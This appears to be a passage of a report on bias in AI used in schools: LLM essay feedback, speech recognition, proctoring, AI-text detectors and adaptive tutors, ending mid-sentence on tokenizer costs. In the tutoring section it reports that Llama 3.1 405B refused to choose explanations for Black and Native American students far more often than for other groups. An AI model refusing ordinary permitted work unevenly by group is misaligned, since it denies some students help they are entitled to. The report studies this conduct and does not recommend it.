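Comments on a draft can matter more than the mark, because students use them to improve. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested the feedback four models gave on 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders. Half were about compulsory community service and half about a rock formation on Mars that looks like a face. The researchers submitted each essay several times, adding a sentence such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student has a learning disability designation," and compared the words in the feedback. Since the essay itself stayed the same, any consistent difference came from the added sentence.

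Students labeled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism from the models than the students they were compared with. Feedback for "Black" students used words such as "powerful" and encouraged them to write about their own experience. The same essay got more comments on evidence and argument when the student was labeled "White." "Hispanic" students and students labeled as English learners more often got advice to use standard English, and feedback for the English learners concentrated on spelling and grammar. Students labeled as low achievers got short corrections and little encouragement.

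For each label, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words that most strongly distinguished its feedback. Calling a student an English learner raised the share of that label's words from 4.9% to 8.7%, and calling a student Black raised the share of that label's words from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose words that were more common under each label, but these are large changes for a single added sentence.

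Some adaptation is reasonable. A student with a learning disability may need feedback in shorter sentences, and a teacher who mentions the disability presumably wants the feedback to account for it. It is much harder to see how a student's race could justify fewer comments on evidence. The study did not measure what students learned from the feedback, but a student who never hears that an argument is weak has little reason to fix it.

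Schools can avoid much of the problem by leaving these labels out. The effects were smaller and less consistent when Tan and colleagues supplied only a name associated with a race or gender. However, schools can't leave the labels out if a product automatically adds the student's profile to every request. Even without labels, models can partly infer who the student is from the writing itself.

### Support and behavior plans

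AI-written plans for struggling students are riskier than feedback on student work in one respect, because there may be no student work to constrain them. In the Common Sense Media test described earlier, AI teacher assistants recommended more punitive measures for students with names common among Black Americans. The effect of names on essay feedback was weak, so a name may matter more when the model has little other information.

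In a stronger test, raters who could not see the students' names would count the punishments and offers of help in many plans for the same incident. The test should also include plans written by teachers. Referring a student to a counselor instead of suspending them could change the student's record, and therefore their score in an early-warning system.

### Older models and newer ones

The models named in these studies came out between 2023 and early 2025. *Marked Pedagogies* used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all now several generations behind the best. Newer models follow instructions better, so they might ignore slang when instructed to. They might also be better at inferring a student's background from an essay, which could make the bias worse. Jadhav and colleagues cite an audit of AI decisions on student selection in which the size and even the direction of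 the bias changed between versions of a model. A school would therefore need to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the model.

### Are human markers any fairer?

Human teachers have similar biases. Research that Tan and colleagues review found that teachers, especially white teachers, tend to overpraise minority students and withhold criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist. Other studies found that teachers expect less of English learners and students with learning disabilities. The models probably learned some of these biases from human-written text. Software has a potential advantage because it can mark an essay without knowing who wrote it, while a teacher usually recognizes her own students' work.

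To find out whether automation makes marking fairer, researchers would need the same essays marked by the usual markers, by the software, and by a panel of experts who don't know who wrote them. They could then compare how far the usual markers' and the software's marks differ from the panel's for each group of students. In this hypothetical example, the panel rates the two groups' essays equally.

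| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Usual markers | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Software | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The software marks both groups slightly too harshly, but it halves the gap between them. A study that compared its marks only with those of the usual markers would count its fairer treatment of group B as an error.

The experts might also be prejudiced, for instance against a dialect. Researchers could check for this by giving different experts versions of the same essay written in different styles. They could also follow the students into their next course. If students from one group regularly did better there than others with the same essay mark, that group's essay marks were probably too low.

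An easy first step would be to have teachers grade the altered essays from Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, with the same instruction to ignore style. Llama took off 1.9 points for slang. Switching to Llama would be fairer to students who use slang if teachers took off three points, but less fair if they took off half a point.

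## Recognising speech, faces and AI-written text

Software that listens to a child read must first work out which words the child said, and software that monitors an exam through a webcam must first find the student's face. An essay-scoring engine doesn't need such a step because it receives the student's words as typed. AI-text detectors, however, also have to infer something, namely whether a person or a machine wrote an essay.

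Developers train these systems on large collections of examples, such as recordings with transcripts. As with early-warning systems, voices, faces and writing styles that are rare in the collection have little influence on what the system learns. The school's software can then attribute a recognition error to the student. A reading program may count a word it could not recognise as one the child could not read, and exam-monitoring software may report a face it could not find as a student who left the room.

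### Children's voices

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

*Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) cites an error rate under 2% for the best automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems on a standard collection of adults reading aloud, and about 40% on a collection of children reading aloud. The two collections differ in more than the speakers' ages, so age may not explain the whole gap. Still, most of the studies reviewed in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) found that systems did worst with children, then teenagers, then older adults, and best with other adults. Most studies found more errors for women than for men, but a few found fewer.

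Dialect also affects the accuracy of speech recognition. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so it came from pronunciation rather than grammar or vocabulary. Current systems probably have lower error rates.

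Recognising a child's reading is easier than general transcription because the software already has the text, but small differences in accuracy can still matter. Suppose two children each read 60 words correctly in a minute, and the software fails to recognise 3% of one child's words and 15% of the other's. It will report 58 and 51 correct words. If the school gives extra reading lessons to everyone below 55, the second child gets lessons she doesn't need. A developer could make the software accept looser matches, but it might then accept "horse" for "house" and miss a child who does need help.

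The problem is worse in languages with few recordings. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes software for Bambara, a language of Mali, that is meant to work offline in schools. Earlier Bambara research had covered radio and conversation but not children reading aloud. *An End-to-End Approach for Child Reading Assessment in the Xhosa Language* (2025), set in South Africa, needed a new collection of children's recordings. It started from a model already trained on other speech, which reduced the number of labeled recordings required. An adult normally gives this kind of test to one child at a time, so without software many schools may have no assessment at all. A rough score could help a teacher in such a school choose what to practice, but it would be a poor reason to hold a child back a year.

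### Texas's spoken-English test

About a million Texas students who are learning English take the Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System (TELPAS) each spring. Before 2018, trained teachers judged their speaking, either in a one-to-one conversation or from what they had heard during the year. Students now speak into a microphone, and software scores most of the recordings. The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English* reports that about half of test takers in grades 4 to 12 got the top speaking score in the four years before the change, compared with about 10% each year since. Students who don't pass often stay in remedial English classes, which can leave no room for electives or advanced courses.

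Students' English can't have got that much worse in a single year, so most of the fall must come from a change in how Texas measured it. The fall doesn't show which measurement was right. Teachers may have rated students they knew generously, and the Texas Education Agency replies that results often shift when a state tests everyone the same way.

The test changed as much as the scoring. To earn the top score, students must answer each prompt for 45 to 90 seconds in academic language, and they get two chances to record. Edith Treviño, a consultant who helps students prepare, compares some prompts to asking a child to identify an orange, which would give even a fluent speaker little to say. She also worries that the software penalizes accents and the occasional word from another language.

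Rescoring gives a rough idea of how much the software contributed. If half of the students still deserved the top score and only software errors reduced the share who got it to 10%, human rescorers would have to raise about 44% of the other scores (40 out of every 90). They actually raised 13% of the speaking scores they reviewed in 2022 and 9% in 2023, so software errors probably explain only a small part of the fall. Rescorers hear the same short recordings, so they can't correct for a badly designed prompt.

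The software may still be at fault. It had set more than 95% of the scores that rose, though people checked roughly a fifth of all answers. In the Spring Branch district, more than a third of over 800 appeals succeeded in 2022, and about half did in 2023. Districts have appealed fewer than 1% of tests, partly because an unsuccessful appeal costs $50, as it does for the state's essay tests. Staff also struggled to get the recordings, so they often had to guess which scores were wrong.

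Texas could settle much of the dispute with a random sample of students. Teachers would interview them in the old way, and people would score the recordings the software marked, without seeing its marks. If the software's scores differed from the human ones, that would point to a problem with the software. A gap between the human scores and the interview results would point to the test's design or to generous teachers. Comparing the results by home language would test Treviño's worry about accents.

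### Faces in remote exams

Remote exam monitoring, or proctoring, spread quickly during the pandemic. The software records students through their webcams and flags events such as a face disappearing, a second person appearing or the internet connection dropping. Respondus Monitor, which at least 1,500 American universities used, also rates each recording as a low, medium or high priority for review and lists the high-priority ones first. The software doesn't determine whether anyone cheated, but an instructor with many recordings and little time will review the high-priority ones first.

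*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes and colleagues, 2022) compared the software's flags for about 357 students in four science and math courses at the University of Louisville in late 2020. The study was observational and used records from real exams.

| Average per exam | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
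| Flags for a missing face | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Men and women got similar numbers of flags overall, but women with darker skin got 5.6 times as many as women with lighter skin, although the darker-skinned group had only 24 women.

Cheating does not seem to explain the gap. The researchers watched 298 of the recordings and saw possible cheating in 12, none of which showed Black students. Eight of the 12 had a low priority rating, so an instructor who relied on the ratings would probably have missed them. Students of different skin tones also moved out of the frame about equally often. However, darker-skinned students had light behind or beside them slightly more often, which may account for some of the missing faces.

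The study covered only 41 students with darker skin, and a few students with dozens of flags could have pulled up the average. It also left out many students with slow internet, because the software often failed to record them. Respondus has had six years to change its product, so these rates may be out of date. Any university that uses such software could repeat the comparison on its own recent exams.

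Other products check a student's identity before the exam begins, and an error there can keep the student out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student, Areeb Khan, whom the program Examplify could not identify in 2020. It blamed poor lighting, so he tried again in his bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment. He suspected that the real problem was his dark skin. (Some software goes further and tries to infer students' emotions, which European law bans in education.)

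### How AI-text detectors work

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model can assign a probability to each word, given the words before it. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so a text with few surprises looks more like a chatbot's. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(each word, given the words before it))

Perplexity is 5 if the model gives every word a probability of one in five, and 50 if it gives every word a probability of one in fifty. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the writing varies from sentence to sentence.

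Other detectors are classifiers, which learn from labeled examples of human and AI writing. They need not use perplexity at all, and it is hard to find out what they do use. A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the page a student copied, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector has no such evidence. The paper also reports anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking autistic students' writing for AI, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

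### Non-native writers

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-generated, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the rate for those essays rose to 57%. When they had it enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to 12%, so students could reduce the risk of a false accusation by using AI to revise their work.

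The two sets of essays differed in topic and in the writers' ages, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. But the vocabulary changes are good evidence that word choice caused many of the errors.

Later studies have reached different conclusions, largely because they tested different detectors. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, confirmed that the TOEFL essays were more predictable than the American ones, but found that non-native writing in Czech was less predictable than native writing. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, while grammar mistakes make it less so. The mistakes mattered more in Czech, which has more complicated word endings. None of the three kinds of detector they tried was systematically biased against non-native writers, but the simplest one, trained mostly on newspapers and magazines, wrongly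 flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tried 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had written before ChatGPT. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing raised the rate of one detector from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't show bias against non-native ones, but it does show how much depends on which detector a teacher happens to pick. (One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing.)

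The best commercial detectors do much better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested two of them on applications, each with several essays, submitted to an American master's program before ChatGPT was released. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants and Pangram for 0.3%, with no sign of a higher rate for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. The error rates were higher when the researchers also counted essays that the detectors labeled "mixed."

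*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) likewise found near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source tools mislabelled up to 78% of human text as AI-written. Commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the researchers' business school. Turnitin, another large supplier, has reported that its detector treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words.

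So the 61% figure no longer applies to the best detectors on normal-length essays. It may still be roughly accurate for a free tool that a teacher finds online.

English learners may now risk being flagged for using AI in ways that are allowed. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. An English learner who writes an essay herself and uses AI to translate a few sentences could get the same flag as someone who wrote nothing. More than 96% of AI rewrites escaped both detectors after "humanizing," a further step that disguises AI text and that students who set out to cheat are the most likely to take.

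### Who says they were wrongly accused

In a 2025 survey that Fortune (2026) cites, 43% of American public school teachers in grades 6 to 12 regularly used AI-text detectors. In *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024), 20% of Black teens said a teacher had flagged their work as AI-generated when it was not, compared with 10% of Latino and 7% of white teens.

These are the students' own accounts, and some may have denied real AI use. The survey also doesn't show whether software or teachers caused the gap. About 70% of the students with flagged work said someone had put their work through a detector, while 27% said nobody had, so some accusations apparently began with a teacher's suspicion alone.

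People's suspicions that a text is AI-written are less reliable than good detection software. When Isley and colleagues mixed equal numbers of human and AI essays, humans had written about a third of those that admissions officers thought were AI-written, according to GPTZero. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, whether or not AI had written them. A school that bans detectors therefore still needs rules for accusing students of using AI.

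### How many flags are wrong

A hypothetical detector checks 1,000 essays from each of two groups of students. AI wrote 10% of the essays in each group, and the detector catches 80% of those. Its false positive rate is 1% for group A and 5% for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 80 |
| Human-written essays | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong flags | 9 | 45 |
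| All flags | 89 | 125 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 36% |

Both groups cheat equally often, but a teacher who treated every flag as proof would make five times as many false accusations in group B as in group A. When fewer students cheat, a larger share of flags is wrong. If AI had written only 2% of the essays, 38% of the flags in group A and 75% of those in group B would be wrong.

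The risk also builds up over time. If errors are independent, a student who writes 20 essays a year without AI has an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in group A and a 64% chance in group B. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student with an unusual style keeps that style. A few students would then be flagged repeatedly, and each flag would seem to confirm the earlier ones.

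For the same reason, checking an essay with a second detector adds less evidence than it seems to. All seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged only about three of the same essays.

### What a school should have besides a flag

Turnitin advises schools not to punish a student on the basis of its score alone. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes how a teacher in Maryland lowered the grade of Ailsa Ostovitz, 17, after a detector gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI. The district had advised teachers not to rely on detectors. After meeting Ostovitz's mother, the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI. Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites whatever they flag, which adds about half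 an hour to each assignment.

John Grady, who teaches near Cleveland, uses a flag from an AI detector only as a reason to look further. If GPTZero gives an essay more than a 50% chance of being AI-written, he checks the revision history to see how long the student worked on it and how much they changed. If the student did little work, he asks them about it. He estimates that about three-quarters of those who used AI admit it, and they rewrite the essay for less credit.

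Before lowering a grade, a school should require at least that much and compare the essay with work the student wrote under supervision. It must already have told students whether they may use grammar checkers and translation. The student should see the evidence and be able to appeal to someone other than the accuser. Appeals can succeed even after a failing grade, as Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*.

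These checks can be unfair too. A student who shares a computer, or drafts on paper and types up the result at a library, may have almost no revision history, so a missing history shouldn't count as proof that AI wrote the work. An English learner may write a good essay and still struggle to defend it aloud to a suspicious teacher. That student should be able to answer in writing or with an interpreter.

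Checking flags also takes time, and schools buy detectors partly to save time. Broward County, in Florida, pays Turnitin more than $550,000 over three years, or about 80 cents per student a year. An official there told NPR that the tool lets teachers scan work quickly. At 20 minutes per flag, checking the 214 flags in the hypothetical example would take about 71 hours. A school that can't spare the time could have students write more of their graded work in class, with extra time for those who need it.

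## Adaptive tutors that underestimate students

An adaptive tutor chooses each exercise according to what the student seems to know, making hundreds of small judgments that nobody tells her about. If it underestimates her, she just gets more practice on something she can already do. By contrast, a student whose essay is wrongly flagged by a detector usually hears about it and can object.

An adaptive tutor records a student's answer, updates its estimate of what she knows, uses that estimate to choose the next exercise, and repeats. Suppose a term has time for 180 exercises. One student needs six exercises per skill before the tutor moves her on, so she covers 30 skills. Another learns just as fast but sometimes has trouble with the wording, so she needs nine per skill and covers 20. By the final test, the second student knows less than the first, and the tutor's low estimate of her has become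 accurate.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Many tutors use Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. For each skill, the software stores the probability that the student knows it. The model allows for slips, when a student who knows the skill answers wrongly, and guesses, when a student who doesn't know it answers correctly. Developers usually estimate the slip and guess rates from past students' answers, and also estimate how many students know the skill at the start and how likely a student is to learn it from each exercise.

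If P is the probability before a wrong answer, the probability afterwards is

P(known, given a wrong answer) = P × slip ÷ [P × slip + (1 − P) × (1 − guess)]

The numerator is the probability that the student knew the skill but slipped. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that she didn't know the skill and didn't guess correctly.

With a prior of 0.5, a guess rate of 0.2 and an assumed slip rate of 0.1, a wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40) = 0.11. But if the exercise was a word problem in unfamiliar English, and students like this one get such problems wrong 30% of the time even when they know the math, the estimate should have been 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.40) = 0.27. The software's estimate is too low because it treats a reading difficulty as a gap in math knowledge.

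Tutors typically move a student on when the estimate reaches 95%. At the assumed rates, and ignoring any learning along the way, two right answers in a row raise the estimate from 50% to that threshold. If the first answer is wrong, it takes four right answers in a row after that. A student who knows the skill has an 81% chance of getting the first two right if she slips 10% of the time, but only 49% if she slips 30% of the time.

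The wording of problems affects measured mastery. Almoubayyed, Bastoni and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 12,374 users of MATHia, an American math tutor, for *Rewriting Math Word Problems to Improve Learning Outcomes for Emerging Readers*. Weaker readers who got clearer versions of the word problems finished them faster and mastered more skills than those who got the originals.

Underestimation is hard to detect by checking a tutor's predictions. Stinar, Lee and colleagues, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, examined two years of MATHia data on 8,549 students. In 2021–22 the weakest quarter of readers answered 69% of questions correctly on the first try, and the model predicted 71%. The other students answered 78% correctly, and the model predicted 75%. If anything, then, the model slightly overestimated the weaker readers.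 But a student who is confused by a question's wording today will probably be confused by similar wording tomorrow, so a model can predict her wrong answers well even if it attributes them to the wrong cause.

The gap between weaker readers and other students also varied widely by skill, which the averages don't show. The model's predictions for weaker readers were 26 percentage points lower on applying exponents but only one point lower on geometric transformations. Some of the exponents gap may be a real difference in math knowledge. Stinar and colleagues suggest that tutors should estimate reading skill separately, so that a wrong answer to a wordy question would count less against the student's math.

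### Algorithmic drift

*Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) examines the long-term effect of such errors by simulating 10,000 learners, who each do 100 exercises. A language model marks their written answers, and it makes no errors for four-fifths of the learners. The other fifth represent students who write non-standard English. They start with the same ability, but the model rejects 5% of their correct answers. The tutor matches the difficulty of each exercise to the learner's estimated ability, and learners improve most when the difficulty matches their true ability.

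The paper's theorem concerns a tutor that adjusts difficulty until students succeed at a target rate. If the grader rejects a share ε of right answers, then

recorded success rate = (1 − ε) × true success rate

If the target success rate is 80% and the grader rejects one in ten correct answers, the tutor will make the exercises easier until the student is actually getting about 89% right, because 0.9 × 89% is about 80%. A teacher looking at success rates would see 80% for every group and would not notice that some students were getting easier exercises than they should.

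Below a certain error rate, the affected students get easier work but still learn from it. Above it, the exercises are too easy to teach them anything and they slowly forget what they knew. If a student stops learning once her true success rate passes some limit, the threshold is

ε* = 1 − target rate ÷ limit

In the paper's default settings the target works out at 50% and the limit at about 52%, which gives a threshold of 4%.

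The 4% threshold is a poor safety limit for real tutors. It is so low because the model makes the implausible assumption that exercises stop being useful when a student would get 52% of them right instead of 50%. If that cutoff were 60%, the threshold would be 17%. When Kamalov and colleagues made learning decline gradually instead of stopping at a cutoff, the collapse came at an error rate of about 8%.

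The table shows how far the affected group had fallen behind by the end of the simulations, on an ability scale from 0 to 1. The neural tracker is a network that estimates ability from all of a student's past answers.

| Right answers rejected | Gap with a simple tracker | Gap with a neural tracker | Gap with a simple tracker and the proposed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.037 | −0.003 | 0.002 |
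| 10% | 0.089 | −0.001 | 0.011 |
| 20% | 0.206 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| 30% | 0.306 | 0.086 | 0.089 |

At a 5% error rate, the affected group ended with a true ability of 0.88, compared with 0.92 for the others, but the simple tracker's estimates were 0.59 and 0.68. A school that relied on those estimates would see a gap more than twice as large as the real one. The neural tracker also underestimated the affected group at every error rate, even where the group learned as much as the others.

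Persistent marking errors caused most of the harm, while low starting estimates alone did little lasting harm. When the tutor began with every estimate 0.2 too low, the gap at a 5% error rate rose only from 0.037 to 0.044, because later answers soon corrected the estimates.

The proposed correction identifies learners whose estimates have stayed well below their classmates' for five exercises in a row. It gives them a slightly harder exercise and, if they pass, immediately raises the estimate to that level. Serving an exercise of random difficulty a tenth of the time was much less effective and left a gap of 0.035.

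The correction may work better in the simulation than it would in a classroom. The simple tracker's estimates were too low for everyone, so almost anything that raised them would help. A learner in this model has at least a one-in-three chance of passing any exercise, however hard, so one pass is weak evidence of ability. A real student who is behind might pass once by luck and then face work she can't do. About half of the harder exercises ended in failure. Kamalov and colleagues tested a harsh case in which each failure stopped the student learning for five exercises and lowered the tracker's estimate of her ability. The correction still removed 79% of the gap at a 5% error rate, but real students might give up.

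In the paper's only test of real software, Kamalov and colleagues wrote 40 correct answers to science and math questions, rewrote them with typical second-language mistakes, and told three small language models to ignore grammar when grading both versions. One model rejected two rewritten answers after accepting the originals, and the other two models rejected none. Two answers are too few to establish a 5% error rate, though the first model was also less confident about 95% of the rewritten versions. Jadhav and colleagues found much smaller style penalties in math than in essays, so a math tutor may make fewer of these errors. A multiple-choice tutor makes none, but its students can still misread the question.

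### More accurate trackers

Better prediction does not guarantee equal treatment either. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited four neural trackers on 15.9 million answers to math questions on the platform Eedi. All four predicted less accurately for students eligible for free school meals or the pupil premium, which are British markers of low income. Accuracy here means how often a tracker rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. The gap was 1.8 percentage points for three trackers and 2.3 for the most accurate.

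That tracker was also about 4 points more accurate overall than the next best, so its predictions for poorer students were probably better too. A school that rejected it because of the wider gap might leave those students with a worse tutor. Lower accuracy also doesn't mean that the trackers underestimated poorer students, because inaccurate predictions can be too high or too low. Reweighting the data and training the tracker to hide group membership made almost no difference, except in one case where the gap closed because the tracker's accuracy fell sharply.

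### Moving on too soon

Tutors can also overestimate students, especially those who learn slowly. Corbett and Anderson had noticed that their original method overestimated students who made many mistakes and so gave them too little practice. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) simulated the effect with slow learners, who had a 5% chance of learning a skill from each exercise, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance. They fitted one knowledge-tracing model to a mixture of the two and compared it with rules that move a student on after several right answers in a row.

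| Rule for moving on | Slow learners who hadn't learned the skill | Fast learners who hadn't | Unneeded exercises per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tracing at 95% | 5.5% | 0.3% | about 5 |
| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | about 4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | about 10 |

Knowledge tracing was still much fairer than giving every student the same number of exercises, which would have required an average of about 46 unneeded exercises per student to get the gap that small.

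Fitting a separate model to each group nearly closed the gap in these simulations, but not in another set where students learned gradually instead of all at once. In that second set, the tutor moved slow learners on when they had a 45% chance of getting the next question right, and fast learners when they had a 56% chance. The software represented each skill as either known or unknown, and no choice of slip and guess rates could make that fit gradual learning.

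An adaptive tutor could harm disadvantaged students by holding them back too long or moving them on too soon. A student who knows the math but struggles with English needs to move on sooner, while one who has missed a lot of school may need more time. Their records of right and wrong answers could be identical, so no single threshold for moving on will suit both.

### Adjusting to knowledge or to identity

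Tutors built on language models may also adjust their explanations before the student has answered anything. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested nine models by giving them a subject and one fact about the student, such as a low income or a disability. The models either chose a ready-made explanation or wrote a new one. The explanations differed most by income and disability and least by sex and race.

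The three main models used simpler language when writing explanations for low-income and disabled students. To explain exchange rates, GPT-4o gave a low-income student a story about swapping apples for oranges, but treated a high-income student as someone who might be involved in international business. The pattern sometimes reversed when the models chose explanations instead of writing them, and GPT-4o picked harder ones for disabled students. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose more than 90% of the time for Black and Native American students and less than 20% of the time for every other group.

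*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on profiles of Indian and American students, each combining several facts about the student. On problems from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations were 0.43 school grades harder to read for high-income Indian students than for low-income ones. The largest gap between the most and least privileged profiles was 2.55 grades. Differences by caste and race were mostly not statistically significant.

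These grade levels come from formulas that count things like word and sentence length, and they don't measure how much physics an explanation contains. Simpler wording can be an advantage, as it was in the MATHia trial. The harm comes when the content shrinks too. In one of the examples that Gupta and colleagues give, Qwen 2.5 explained a circuit problem to a wealthy student at one of India's most selective colleges and reached the answer. For a disabled, low-income student from a rural area, it spent so long on basic definitions that it hit the length limit before getting there. (Both versions also gave the capacitor's voltage as 100 volts, when it is about 173.)

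A tutor that goes back to fractions because a student got three fraction questions wrong is responding to what she knows. Her family's income is very weak evidence of whether she understands capacitors, especially if she has already passed a difficult entrance exam. A blind student may need a diagram described in words, but the tutor should still give the whole solution. A tutor should also use Spanish when a student asks for it, but Weissburg and colleagues found that models often answered in Spanish when told only that the student was Hispanic, even though the request was in English.

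Developers can test for this by giving a tutor identical answers from students with different backgrounds and checking that it assigns work of the same difficulty. They can also check that the difficulty changes when the answers differ and the background stays the same. The two studies gave the models no student answers, so they resemble a student's first minute with a tutor. Weissburg and colleagues suggest that a model might correct itself as it gets more information about the student, but it might not if its early explanations are so simple that she never has a chance to show what she can do. The models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

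### Faster completion and ways out of the loop

Easier exercises take less time and produce more right answers. A developer who tunes a tutor to raise completion or success rates will tend to make the work easier, and an underestimated student may then look like a success. A school short on time could also lower the standard for moving on. In Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation, requiring three right answers in a row instead of five saved five or six exercises per skill, but it raised the share of slow learners who moved on without learning the skill from 0.4% to 10.3%.

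Stinar and colleagues cite a study in which a lower standard increased learning, because the benefit of covering more topics outweighed the loss from learning each one less thoroughly. To tell whether a lower standard helps, a school has to measure what students know across the whole course, including the topics the tutor never gave them.

The most useful check is a short test that the tutor doesn't choose. Everyone gets the same questions in plain language and can hear them read aloud, and a person marks a sample of the written answers. If students from one group regularly do better on this test than other students with the same tutor estimates, the tutor is underestimating them. Schools should compare results overall and by skill, though some gaps will appear by chance when there are few students per skill. They can also track how much new material each group reaches, which would reveal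 a student who gets 80% right on work she was ready to move past months ago.

Students should be able to try a harder exercise whenever they want, and a failed attempt shouldn't lower the tutor's estimate of their skill. If a student has been stuck on one skill for a long time, a teacher can ask her to explain a problem aloud and move her on if she understands it. This takes a few minutes per student, so a school that bought the tutor to free up teachers' time will free up less of it.

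## Who has access to AI and who is taught to use it well

Students without a device cannot use an adaptive tutor, whether or not it is biased. About 6 billion people used the internet in 2025 and 2.2 billion did not, according to the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025). In the United States, teachers in most schools already use AI, and the bigger differences are in who teaches students and staff to use it well.

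### Connections, devices and electricity

Odendaal (2026), in *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains*, reports that 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 94% in high-income countries. The number of people offline fell by only about 100 million in a year. ITU's *Facts and Figures* also describes a wide urban-rural gap in regions where few people are online, and a lack of progress in closing the gender gap.

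CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion* reports that fast 5G networks cover 84% of people in high-income countries but only 4% in low-income ones, and that people in high-income countries use nearly eight times as much mobile data. The 5G gap matters less for text chatbots, which work on much slower networks. But voice tutors need more data, and children who can't yet type depend on speech.

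UNESCO's 2023 *Global Education Monitoring Report* found that one in four primary schools had no electricity and only 40% had an internet connection. In 2020, about 46% of the world's households had a computer, and UNICEF and ITU estimated that two-thirds of children aged 3 to 17, about 1.3 billion, had no internet at home. These figures have probably improved since. Software that works offline, like the Bambara reading program described earlier, doesn't need a connection but still needs a charged device.

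Disabled students often need extra equipment. A blind student can't use a chatbot without a screen reader or a voice interface. In 2022 the World Health Organization and UNICEF reported that the share of people who had the assistive products they needed ranged from 3% in some poor countries to 90% in some rich ones.

### Free and paid models

Most leading chatbots have a free version with tighter limits and less access to the most capable models. A standard subscription has cost about $20 a month, or $240 a year, since 2023. The World Bank classifies countries as low-income if their average income is below roughly $1,100 per person, so a year's subscription costs more than a fifth of the average income in a country near the top of that group.

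Companies sometimes offer paid AI tools for free. In late 2025, OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of its cheapest paid plan. Such offers help while they last, but a school that builds its lessons around a free tool may later have to pay for it or redo the lessons.

Free models also improve quickly, and today's are better than the ones subscribers paid for a few years ago. A student with no other help may gain a great deal from a free model and still fall behind a student with the paid version.

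### Why some languages use more tokens

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into units called tokens, which companies also use to set charges. Developers build the list of possible tokens from a large sample of text. The usual method starts with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the pair that most often appears side by side. The sample is usually mostly English, so common English words become single tokens. A Burmese character starts as three bytes, and the software merges few of these bytes if the sample contains little Burmese.

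Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues compared translations of the same sentences in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023). Some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. This matters because

cost = number of tokens × price per token

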